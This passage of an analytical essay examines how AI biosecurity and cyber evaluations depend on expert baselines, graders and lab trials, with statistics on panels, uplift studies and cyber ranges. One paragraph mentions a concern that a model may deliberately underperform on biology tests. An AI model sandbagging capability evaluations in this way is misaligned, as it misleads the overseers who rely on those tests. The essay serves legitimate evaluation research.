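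OpenAI has kept using both the test and the original 12 people. When the test was new, Wallace and colleagues trained an open model to be as capable as possible in biology, and it still fell short of the experts at debugging protocols. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 48.0%, well above the threshold. OpenAI noted that this was lower than GPT-5.5's score. It suggested that the test might be saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones, and that the difference could be noise. Noise is plausible because a score near 48% has a standard error of about seven percentage points on 52 questions, or four on all 156.

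Astra's 48.4% rises to 63.5% if refusals count as successes. This is one of the two tests that OpenAI may retire, but the company's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, still included a section on it. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again reported a set of biological tests for the same level of risk. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on that card, thezvi says that results at this level "regressed slightly" and worries that a model might underperform on purpose. If scores have stopped rising with ability, a small drop doesn't show whether that worry is justified.

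Calling a test saturated is odd when the unadjusted scores are still below 50%. One possible explanation is that some of the remaining questions have several defensible answers and the rubric accepts only the one the writer had in mind. Strong specialists could check this by working through the questions the models keep failing, though this would take more expert time.

### What 12 people can establish

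Suppose that the 12 baseliners were a random sample of qualified biologists. The true 80th percentile is the score that 80% of all such biologists fall below, so each baseliner has a 0.8 chance of being below it. The number *K* who are below it follows a binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = C(12, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(12 − k)

The chance that all 12 people score below the true 80th percentile is 0.8^12, or about 7%. If they do, any threshold within the range of their scores is too low, and a model passes too easily. OpenAI would need 21 people to bring this chance below 1%.

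The formula also gives a range for the true 80th percentile. It lies between the seventh-lowest and highest of the twelve scores whenever *K* is between 7 and 11, which has a probability of 0.053 + 0.133 + 0.236 + 0.283 + 0.206, or about 0.91. The range covered by the top half of the scores is therefore a 91% confidence interval for the 80th percentile. The same method works for OpenAI's other two expert panels, although it doesn't account for people answering different questions on the virology test.

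| Test | Baseliners | OpenAI's threshold | Range for the true 80th percentile | Chance that the range contains it | Astra's score, without and with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 | 36.4% | Sixth-best to best score | 91% | 48.4%, 63.5% |
| ProtocolQA | 19 | 54% | Eighth-best to second-best score | 89% | 41.4%, 45.4% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 36 | 31% | 12th-best to fourth-best score | 91% | 55.8%, 63.1% |

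With 12 people, the range for the 80th percentile extends up to the highest score. If that score was 55% on TroubleshootingBench, Astra's unadjusted 48.4% could still be below the true 80th percentile. The range no longer depends on the top three scores when there are 36 people, so one exceptional virologist can't stretch it.

The uncertainty matters more on ProtocolQA, because a developer could use a score below the threshold to argue that a model needs no extra protections. If the eighth-best of the 19 biologists scored under 45%, the true 80th percentile could be lower than Astra's adjusted score. The uncertainty made no practical difference for Astra, which passed the other three thresholds and which OpenAI already treats as capable of giving novices meaningful help. But a less capable model could be close to the threshold on several tests at once, and comparing it with a panel of 12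 or 19 experts could then easily give the wrong answer.

These figures account only for random sampling error. They assume a random sample, and OpenAI doesn't say how it found its 12 biologists. If the people who volunteer are weaker than the profession as a whole, recruiting more of them through the same channel would measure volunteers more precisely but still underestimate the profession. A larger panel would take more expert time, but publishing the 12 individual scores without names would not. Outsiders could then see whether Astra beat all 12 biologists or only most of them.

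## Grading attack plans: Amazon's four-domain uplift study

After 12 biologists had answered the TroubleshootingBench questions, OpenAI could reuse their scores as a baseline for one model after another. Trials in which people write attack plans don't allow this, because testing another model requires a new set of plans, and experts have to read every plan.

In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues published one of the largest of these trials, in which non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and 67 experts graded the plans. Amazon's earlier testing was much smaller. In its Nova technical report, Amazon (2025) described hiring Deloitte to test for biological risk and Nemesys Insights to test for radiological and nuclear risk. For the planning exercise, Nemesys had eight experts write the plans themselves.

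### Three groups, two comparisons

The organisers invited more than 7,000 people. Over 2,000 registered, and 527 became usable participants. Each participant received a profile of a fictional attacker with limited money and a fixed goal, then wrote a plan covering stages such as obtaining materials and avoiding arrest.

The crossover group spent six hours writing plans with ordinary internet search, then returned on a second day for four hours to revise them with the model. The other two groups attended for only one day. The control group used search, and the treatment group had the model.

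Gupta and colleagues compared the treatment group's plans with all the first-day plans written without the model to find out whether it helped people plan from scratch. They call a gain in this comparison generative uplift. They also compared the crossover group's revised plans with the originals, and they call an improvement over the originals revisionist uplift.

A weakness of the second comparison is that the crossover group had four extra hours as well as the model. Some people would have improved their plans in that time with a search engine alone. Bringing the control group back to revise without the model would have separated the two effects, but it would have given the experts another 178 plans to grade, an increase of a quarter.

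### How much the experts had to read

Two technical and two operational experts scored each plan independently, without knowing whether its writer had used the model. A third expert of the same kind joined them if a pair's scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale or their probability estimates differed by at least 30 percentage points.

The published group sizes add up to 531 people, four more than the 527 in the text, and Gupta and colleagues don't explain the difference. The 178 people in the crossover group wrote two plans each, which brings the total to 709. Each plan was graded four to six times, so there were roughly 2,800 to 4,250 gradings, an average of 42 to 63 for each of the 67 experts.

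The figure of 67 experts doesn't match the study's breakdown of 46 technical and 32 operational experts, which adds up to 78. The study probably counted some people twice. The technical total includes 11 radiological and 11 nuclear experts, who were largely the same people. If the two groups were identical, there were 35 technical experts, and adding the 32 operational experts gives 67.

The panels also differ in ways the average doesn't show. In the table below, the lower figure applies if each plan had two graders of that kind, and the higher figure applies if it had three.

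| Panel | Plans | Experts | Plans per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, technical | 182 | 12 | 30 to 46 |
| Biological, technical | 184 | 12 | 31 to 46 |
| Radiological, technical | 163 | 11 | 30 to 44 |
| Nuclear, technical | 180 | 11 | 33 to 49 |
| Radiological and nuclear, if the same 11 people did both | 343 | 11 | 62 to 94 |
| Operational, all four domains | 709 | 32 | 44 to 66 |

A technical expert made 17 judgements to grade each biology plan. The expert scored each of five stages for accuracy and completeness, estimated each stage's chance of success, and then estimated two probabilities for the whole plan. The paper gives no grading times, but if each plan took 30 minutes, grading the whole study would have taken about 1,400 to 2,100 expert hours, or 8 to 12 times as long as the ABC-Bench baseline.

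Even so, each biologist would have spent only 15 to 23 hours on it, or two to three working days, which one company can ask of 12 people once. But if five developers each ran the biology part twice a year with this panel, every biologist would have at least 307 plans a year to grade, which would take about 150 hours at the same pace. All five developers would also rely on the same 12 people's opinions.

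### How far the graders disagreed

Gupta and colleagues report no statistic for agreement between graders, and they don't say how many plans needed grading by a third person. McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Their standard applies to benchmarks, so the Amazon study didn't have to follow it, but readers of an uplift trial need this information just as much.

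A third expert may have been needed often if a large gap between the first two technical experts on a single judgement was enough to call one in, though the paper doesn't make clear whether it was. If the two had only a 5% chance of a large gap on each judgement, and the judgements were independent, the chance of at least one large gap across 17 judgements would be 1 − 0.95^17, or 58%.

The study averaged the third expert's scores with the others, so adding a third expert didn't settle disputes either. If two experts scored a stage at 2 and 8 and the third scored it at 7, the final score would be 5.7, although two of the three thought the stage was good.

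The appendices show how much the technical and operational panels' estimates differed. Both panels estimated the chance that a plan as a whole would deliver the weapon and the chance that it would cause mass casualties, except in the nuclear scenario, where they estimated only the chance of delivering the material. The figures below are averages for the plans written or revised with the model.

| Domain | Delivery: technical panel | Delivery: operational panel | Study's threshold | Mass casualties: technical panel | Mass casualties: operational panel | Study's threshold |
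|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 11% | 23% | 55% | 11% | 19% | 3% |
| Biological | 7% | 25% | 26% | 2.6% | 19.6% | 4% |
| Radiological | 23% | 25% | 7% | 21% | 21% | 2% |
| Nuclear | 8% | 14% | 17% | – | – | – |

The panels agreed closely on the radiological plans but hardly at all on the biological ones. Biologists gave the average biological plan about a 1 in 38 chance of causing mass casualties, while the operational experts gave it about 1 in 5. These averages cover 94 plans, so a few unusual graders can't explain the gap. The operational experts weren't qualified to find faults in the science, so they may have assumed it would work.

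Gupta and colleagues compared the lower of the two panels' figures with each threshold. This is reasonable if the lower figure comes from the people who understand the plan's weakest part, but it makes a threshold harder to reach. The operational panel's estimate for mass casualties in biology was almost five times the threshold, yet the study recorded that measure as below the threshold. Using the higher figures wouldn't have changed the overall biology result, because both panels' estimates for delivery were under 26%.

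Random disagreement within a panel is less of a problem, because the study compares group averages. Let σ_p be the true spread between plans, σ_g the spread between graders of the same plan, *n* the number of plans in a group and *k* the number of graders per plan. If the graders' errors are independent, the standard error of the group's average is

√((σ_p² + σ_g²/*k*) / *n*)

If σ_p is 15 percentage points and σ_g is 20, both invented figures, then 45 plans with two graders each give a standard error of 3.1 points. Using four graders per plan reduces it to 2.7. Doubling the number of plans instead requires the same number of gradings and reduces it to 2.2. Two graders per plan therefore looks like a sensible use of scarce experts, if the organisers can find enough participants. It works less well if a few harsh graders happened to receive more plans from one group than another. The paper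 doesn't explain how the organisers assigned plans to graders.

### What RAND and OpenAI did in 2024

The earlier studies could use other ways of grading because they had far fewer plans or much shorter answers. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of RAND, a US research organisation, had 15 small teams plan biological attacks, some with a language model and others with only the internet. Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans on a 9-point scale, then met for two days to discuss and rescore them. Among the 12 main teams, those with a model scored 0.22 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.64). The study would have needed about ten times as many teams to detect a difference that small.

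The grading process was associated with a larger change in scores than the model was. Scores fell by an average of more than 0.50 points during the formal discussion. One team started late, so only four experts graded its plan, and they did so without the discussion. That plan received the highest score, 5.24. If its score had also fallen by half a point, it would have dropped to 4.74, behind a plan that scored 5.11.

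Discussion is also slow. If the meeting lasted two eight-hour days, it used 128 expert hours on 14 plans, or about nine hours per plan. At that rate, Amazon's 709 plans would have needed almost 6,500 hours. Mouton and colleagues found that their experts had mostly agreed from the start, and suggested saving discussion for large discrepancies. Amazon's trial takes a similar approach but adds a third grader where RAND would have held a discussion.

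RAND combined each plan's biology and security scores with a geometric mean, the square root of their product, because an attack needs both parts to work. Applying the same formula to Amazon's two biology estimates for mass casualties, 2.6% and 19.6%, gives 7.1%, above the 4% threshold. Whether the biological plans count as reliable enough to worry about on this measure therefore depends on which of two defensible formulas is used.

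OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) had 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students each complete five research tasks. One expert from the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific scored the answers, a second expert confirmed the scores and an AI grader checked them again. Each expert may have read about 500 answers, many more than anyone on Amazon's panels. The answers were much shorter than attack plans, since each task took 20 to 30 minutes, and the rubrics specified what a correct answer should contain. But if the second expert saw the first one's scores before confirming them, the two judgements weren't independent. OpenAI didn't publish a figure for agreement between graders either.

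Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Gryphon had also written the tasks and rubrics, and it supplied two of the eight graders and 18 of the 45 team members in RAND's study. The two studies came out within weeks of each other and depended on the same small firm for expert judgement.

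### The radiological result and the retest

Amazon's trial found material uplift only in the radiological domain. Uplift counted as material if, on at least one measure, the groups with the model did better by at least 10% of the scale and the difference was statistically significant, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. The written account of the radiological result mentions only generative uplift on technical measures and doesn't name a measure that passed both comparisons.

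Gupta and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of tests. A biology plan has 29 measures across the two panels. If the correction covered all of them, each would have had to be significant at the 0.17% level. This reduces false alarms but makes a real effect easier to miss. OpenAI argued in 2024 that missing a real effect could be by far the more harmful error in a test of dangerous abilities. The biologists in OpenAI's study gained 0.88 points on a scale from 1 to 10. That is 9.8% of the scale's range, so the gain would have fallen just short of Amazon's 10% requirement even if it had been significant. Finding no material uplift in the other three domains is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it may appear.

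Amazon responded to the radiological result by adding training data aimed at the problem and updating its content filter. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in follow-up testing under the same framework, but they don't give the number of participants or graders. Repeating the radiological part at its original size would take 120 new participants and between 652 and 978 gradings. Amazon could reduce the number of gradings to between 484 and 726 by reusing the control group's 42 plans, but the experts would then have scored the old and new plans months apart, and their standards might have shifted.

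A successful retest would also be easy to over-interpret. The paper's summary table calls the radiological result "slightly above" the threshold, and a result that is retested because it was just over the threshold will often come in lower the next time by chance. To show that the changes to the model caused the improvement, Amazon would need to test the original and modified versions side by side, which would require more plans and more grading.

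Gupta and colleagues think relying on human experts significantly constrains cost and scale. They suggest having AI systems score plans first and experts check the scores. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* offers preliminary support for this approach. OpenAI, however, attributed most of its costs to security, the number of participants and the time each one needed, rather than to expert graders. It also limited the number of participants because every trial exposes more people to hazardous information. Adding graders would not reduce those costs or that exposure.

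### What experts can judge from a plan

Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the expert graders were predicting what would happen. Because participants had worked under time pressure, the instructions let graders give a brief plan a high score for completeness if they were fairly sure its writer could have added the missing detail. Graders would probably find this easier to assume when a plan sounded confident.

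The grading could favour the model. In OpenAI's study, people with GPT-4 wrote longer answers with more relevant details, but OpenAI couldn't tell whether they had found more information or only written more of it down. Amazon's staff removed remarks that revealed the use of a model, but a grader might still recognise the style. Publishing how often graders could guess which participants had used the model would show whether the blinding worked.

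The experts' probabilities are also hard to take literally. To set its chemical thresholds, the study used a database of 387 past plots. Of these, 214 led to the use of a chemical, and 11 of those attacks, or about 5%, caused at least 100 casualties. Amazon's technical experts gave the average chemical plan an 11% chance of delivery and the same chance of mass casualties, which implies that almost every attack that went ahead would cause mass casualties. All of the trial's scenarios aimed at mass casualties, and many of the real plots may not have, but the difference is still very large.

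Comparisons between groups are more trustworthy than these absolute figures, because a panel's general optimism affects both groups alike. A comparison can still mislead if the scores leave out whatever would stop a real attacker. The graders rated the model's teaching at least as good as an experienced PhD-level instructor's in 69% of the chemical sample, yet the chemical plans showed no material uplift. Perhaps the participants couldn't use the instruction well, or a search engine had already given them enough to write a similar plan.

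Experts can find a wrong quantity or a missing step in a written plan, but they can't tell from it whether the writer would notice a contaminated culture or know what to do when a procedure failed for no obvious reason. Mouton and colleagues also assessed only the planning, and expected the laboratory work to be harder.

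## Running a laboratory trial: the Active Site study of 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to work in a laboratory, and let half of them use AI. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, call it the largest and longest trial of AI help for novices in a physical laboratory.

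A written test measures a model's knowledge. In a laboratory, the result also depends on whether the novice asks the right question, notices a wrong answer and has the manual skill to follow a correct one. Even on a written test, novices seem to use only part of a model's knowledge. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, novices with AI scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%, although the novices may have used older models.

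A laboratory trial also measures how often novices succeed without AI, which METR's post describes as a major point of disagreement before the Active Site study. A model that doubles the success rate still leaves success rare if hardly any novices can produce a virus with the help of a search engine, but if half of them can, the lack of AI wasn't much of a barrier.

### Eight weeks at the bench

Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone in four-hour sessions, five days a week. The five tasks were measuring small volumes with a pipette, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The cell, DNA and virus tasks formed the core sequence, and the trial's main outcome was whether a participant completed all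 three.

Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The control group had internet access with AI tools blocked. The AI group had internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that can block hazardous requests.

Instruments did most of the scoring, so the study didn't need a panel like Amazon's 67 graders. For example, a machine counted the living cells, and a sequencing company read the assembled DNA. Two coordinators collected and shuffled the samples so that the staff who assessed them couldn't tell which group they came from. The domain experts worked mostly on the design, choosing tasks that resembled the worrying ones and deciding what counted as success.

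Active Site chose incompatible materials for the tasks, so the products of one couldn't be used to make something dangerous in the next. This made the trial safe but less realistic. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that nobody can test biology from end to end, and more experts wouldn't change that.

### Nine successes

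Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes were too few to estimate the difference precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

Active Site had expected many more successes. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a companion survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, covered 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. The respondents had also expected many more successes.

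| Completion of the core sequence | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site's assumption, from pilot simulations | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The pilots suggested that 53% of the control group would manage to grow cells, close to the actual 55.3%. They also led to the assumption that 85.5% of people with AI would manage to assemble DNA, which was far too high. Only 12 of the 77 (15.6%) did.

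These errors matter because the expected success rates determine how many participants a trial needs. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, the number in each group is roughly

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the true success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it. Active Site's assumptions give 72, close to the 75 it planned for. But if 6.6% succeed without AI, detecting even a doubling to 13.2% would take about 350 people per group, or 700 in total.

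The results for partial progress were clearer. In the AI group 68.8% grew cells, 13.5 percentage points more than in the control group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). It was significant (p = 0.025) among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four tasks separately. A Bonferroni correction like the one in Amazon's study would have required a p-value below 0.0125.

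The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a group that gets more people started on a task will tend to stay ahead at the later steps.

After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helped at all. A modest benefit is therefore most likely, and a threefold one looks unlikely, at least for these models and novices.

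### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The natural explanation for the poor results was that the novices lacked tacit knowledge. A chatbot can describe how to handle cells, but it can't give someone the manual skill to do it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, used the notebooks to reconstruct what people in the AI group had done when assembling DNA. The original trial had recorded 56 of them as requesting the right pieces, but many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the manual work was therefore up to 41%, compared with the 21% that the original records implied.

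Choosing the pieces takes no manual skill, and the models often gave bad advice about it. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that models quickly produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect.

The 41% figure is probably too high for novices in general, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. SecureBio also has an interest in the answer, since the trial raised doubts about how reliably written tests like its own predict laboratory success. Still, a notebook is better evidence of what someone did than a list of requested materials. The analysis came out more than 14 months after the last session, by which time developers had replaced all the models in the trial.

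### What the trial cost

Luca Righetti, another of the trial's senior authors, puts the cost at $1.9 million in METR's post, or about $12,400 per participant. Participants attended 37 sessions on average and spent some 22,600 hours in the laboratory in total. The trial therefore cost about $84 per participant-hour, including staff and equipment.

LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million, 1.5 times as much as the trial, though the Virology Capabilities Test cost far less than either. The comparison with LAB-Bench makes the trial look like better value than it is, because a developer can run LAB-Bench on a new model without recruiting anyone, whereas the trial's result applies only to models from mid-2025. Righetti responds that benchmarks also go out of date quickly.

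He recommends about two trials a year, which would cost $3.8 million annually at the original price. AI companies could share the cost, or a government institute could pay it. This sum seems unlikely to be the main obstacle for companies that already commission benchmarks at similar prices.

The trial drew on dozens of specialists, though most of them probably gave it a few hours or days. Four people worked mainly on it for more than a year, designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. The paper lists 12 authors, a ten-member advisory board, three adjudicators and a two-person biosafety committee. Staff at SecureBio, RAND, Johns Hopkins University and six AI companies also helped with design and operations.

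### Is talent the main barrier?

Righetti argues that talent, especially in operations, limits the number of trials more than cost does. For this trial, operations meant finding 153 people who were free every weekday for two months, keeping them coming, and preventing the control group from using AI. Active Site did this well. At least 35 sessions were attended by 84% of participants, and only four people in the control group later reported using AI to help with the study. A less capable team could easily have ended up with half a control group and no usable result.

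The post also advertises jobs at Active Site, which is a reason to emphasise hiring. And talent and cost are hard to separate, since an organisation with more money can offer higher salaries. Hospitals and drug companies regularly run trials with human participants, and their staff know how to recruit people and keep records. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of uplift trials, calls fields such as medicine and economics "severely underleveraged" in this work. Someone who has managed drug trials would need to learn about AI models and laboratory safety, but that seems much easier than training a new virologist.

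The trial's main weakness was that the team misjudged how hard the tasks were. It relaxed the pipetting requirement on the second day because so few people were passing. After the sessions ended, but before it knew which group each participant had been in, it cut the target for virus production to a fifth, because the small quantities of DNA it had supplied made the original target unrealistic. Larger pilots would probably have caught these problems, but they would have required more money and more time from people who know the techniques.

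Cost would also matter more in a trial big enough to settle the question. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed. If half of the $1.9 million was fixed and the rest rose with the number of participants, a trial with 700 people would cost about $5.3 million. A group of developers could still afford that, but it is nearly twice the price of LAB-Bench.

Release schedules are a harder limit, because hiring more people cannot shorten eight weeks of laboratory work to one. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and Active Site gave its AI group two of them partway through. The paper came out six months after the last session. Jasper Götting, head of AI research at SecureBio, told The Irish Times that a jump in cyber ability is easy to detect, but that detecting one in biology would typically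 take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments".

Righetti's twice-yearly trials would avoid this problem by running separately from releases and checking whether the quicker benchmarks can be trusted. At the original pace, two trials a year would need at least eight full-time people, which is not many for a whole industry. Righetti acknowledges that the plan works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release. A developer can't do that once people have downloaded the model, as they can with Reflection AI's Beam.

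He also says that adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. That is true if the same people get one more model to choose from, as happened in this trial, but then nobody can tell which model helped. Comparing two models properly requires another group of participants. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained about reviewers who ask for results on a different model, as though a trial were a benchmark that researchers could rerun.

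The supply of domain experts is the main limit on trials in which experts are the participants. Righetti wants trials of whether AI helps teams of experts design new threats, and expects these to be much harder to staff than novice trials. An expert trial of the same size and length as the novice trial would need 22,600 hours from experts. At an assumed $100 an hour, their fees alone would be about $2.3 million, more than the whole novice trial cost. Recruiting the experts would be even harder than paying them. SecureBio had 36 virologists for the human baseline of its virology test, and they only had to answer questions. An expert trial of this size would need more than four times as many people, each willing to spend half of every working day on it for two months.

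A trial with experts could be smaller or shorter. Experts would succeed more often than novices, which makes differences easier to detect, and each person could do some tasks with AI and others without it. However, experts vary widely in skill, so two small groups may not be comparable. Success is also harder to define when the task is to invent something new, and judging it would probably take more experts.

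### Sixteen interviews in a small field

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed people who had run, or were running, trials of AI's effect on human performance. They found candidates through published studies and interviewees' suggestions. They approached 53 people and interviewed 16. (The paper reports a participation rate of 32%, but 16 out of 53 is 30%.) In the later rounds, interviewees often named people who were already on the list, and one said that "the AI uplift world, it's still kind of small".

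This suggests that few people had experience of such trials, and fewer still in the hazard fields, since the interviews also covered subjects such as education and law. Ten of the 16 interviewees had worked on only one trial. But asking for referrals finds people who know each other and can miss whole groups outside their network. Fourteen of the interviewees worked at US institutions and only one at an AI company. Three of the 16 trials they discussed were not expected to be published, so what the organisers learned may never reach anyone else. The interviews also did not measure how many people could run a trial if hired.

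Interviewees said that real attackers won't volunteer, so researchers use students or professionals as stand-ins, whose motives and circumstances differ from attackers'. They said specialists are willing to take part but cost too much. One researcher who studied the use of AI in legal work, for example, recruited law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Some teams chose a smaller, more carefully selected group to keep people from dropping out, and accepted that it was less representative.

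Active Site made similar compromises. Anyone with a daytime job would have struggled to attend, which helps explain why 81% of participants were undergraduates. A determined attacker might be older, more motivated and free to practise at night, whereas participants weren't allowed to study the tasks outside their sessions.

### The same names again

Shen Zhou Hong and Xavier Roberts-Gaal co-wrote the RAND study and also worked on the Active Site trial, which was under way during the RAND interviews, so the interviews are not entirely independent support for Righetti's view of the field. Other people have also worked on several hazard evaluations.

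| Person | Part in the Active Site trial | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Shen Zhou Hong | Joint first author | RAND's interviews |
| Jasper Götting, SecureBio | Adjudicator; helped with design and operations | First author of the Virology Capabilities Test |
| Samira Nedungadi, SecureBio | Helped with design and operations | ABC-Bench |
| Jon Sanders, SecureBio | Helped with design and operations | SecureBio and RAND's analysis of the notebooks |
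| Ella Guest, RAND | Helped with design and operations | RAND's 2024 trial of attack planning; RAND's interviews |
| Patricia Paskov, RAND | Helped with design and operations | RAND's interviews; the review of 115 human baselines |
| Lennart Justen | Adjudicator | The benchmark comparison that Active Site used to choose its AI models |

The overlap probably didn't affect the numbers much. Instruments produced most of the measurements, and the adjudicators decided only which participants had attended enough to count in the secondary analysis, without knowing which group each was in. The overlap could have affected the design more, because if the people who wrote the virology test also advised on which laboratory tasks to include, both evaluations may rest on the same assumptions about where novices get stuck. Independent review is also harder, because many of the specialists who know these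 trials best helped with this one.

### Los Alamos and the missing successor

A smaller trial shows that a laboratory can staff this work with people from outside that circle. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran it at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, and published it as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* two months before the Active Site paper. None of the four authors is credited in the larger trial. OpenAI provided the model, and the authors thank two of its staff, including Tejal Patwardhan, first author of OpenAI's 2024 study of biological planning.

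Ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five had ChatGPT and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three people with ChatGPT and one without it finished on the first attempt. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time. After those who failed had tried again, laboratory tests confirmed the protein for three people with ChatGPT and two without. A specialist helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. This help also took up expert time that Active Site's design didn't need.

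Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such trials take weeks to months and aren't viable for every new model. They also argue that, because people vary too much, researchers should stop aiming for statistical significance and instead record in detail how AI changes what novices do. Active Site's experience partly supports them. Its main comparison was inconclusive even with 153 people, while the notebooks and chat logs revealed a specific kind of bad advice. But the trial needed a control group to show that novices with only the internet did about as well on the core sequence as those with AI.

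The Los Alamos team suggests that a consortium run one or more large trials, find the points where AI makes a difference, and turn those into benchmarks. Choosing the right pieces of DNA would be an obvious candidate for a benchmark, because it is done entirely on a computer.

Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* announces a large wet-lab study of novices that the Forum is funding with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention. This is almost certainly the Active Site trial, since the Active Site paper lists both organisations among its funders. Hong and colleagues describe the other public wet-lab studies, including work by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, as rare and either very small or short. No trial of 2026 models seems to have been published by early November 2026, although two more trials should have taken place by then on Righetti's schedule.

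Lack of money is becoming a weaker reason not to run such trials. The UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab is meant partly to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, and its budget could pay for dozens of trials on Active Site's scale. It would need people to run them, and AI companies are hiring from the same field. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, who led the study in which novices took the virology test with AI, moved from the data company Scale AI to OpenAI in June.

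## Building cyber tests and timing security professionals: the UK AISI range and METR's long tasks

Active Site needed laboratory instruments to check whether its novices had succeeded. In most cyber tests a program can check this, so the scarce experts are needed to build the test and to measure how long a skilled person takes to finish it.

Offensive-security professionals build and check the test networks. They also either attempt the tasks while being timed or estimate how long a colleague would need. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed about a cyber study worried that its practice environments weren't close enough to real ones: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

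### Who built "The Last Ones"

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it.

AISI writes that it built the range, but *Cyber Ranges for AI* (2026), a datasheet from the security company SpecterOps, quotes AISI thanking SpecterOps for its expertise in "designing and building" AISI's ranges. Outside professionals therefore did a substantial part of the work, though neither organisation says how many people or hours it took.

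SpecterOps says its designers reuse routes they have followed in real clients' networks. This is like a virologist writing questions from failed experiments. Each scenario has a known path to completion. SpecterOps has dozens of ready-made scenarios and markets them to governments and AI companies. Two customers who bought the same scenario would have tests with the same flaws, as SecureBio's customers do. In its datasheet, which is also advertising, SpecterOps describes long attacks across large networks as an area where current models struggle, but the datasheet dates from April 2026, the month in which Anthropic announced the first model to finish "The Last Ones".

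The 20-hour estimate is harder to trace. In its accounts of the results, AISI doesn't explain how it reached the estimate or mention anyone who has completed the range, timed or untimed. SpecterOps advertises comparisons with human completion rates, which suggests that people have attempted some of its ranges, but the datasheet contains no rates or times. Checking that the route works doesn't show how long a newcomer would take, because the person checking already knows how to avoid the dead ends. An error of a factor of two in either direction wouldn't be surprising.

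Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing*, a later version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. The later version also finished AISI's only other range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. The networks had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts, so AISI doesn't claim that these models could successfully attack a well-defended company.

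None of these results depends on the 20-hour estimate. If it is wrong, Mythos Preview still finished the range, but it may have done work that would take a skilled person 10 or 40 hours.

### From human times to a time horizon

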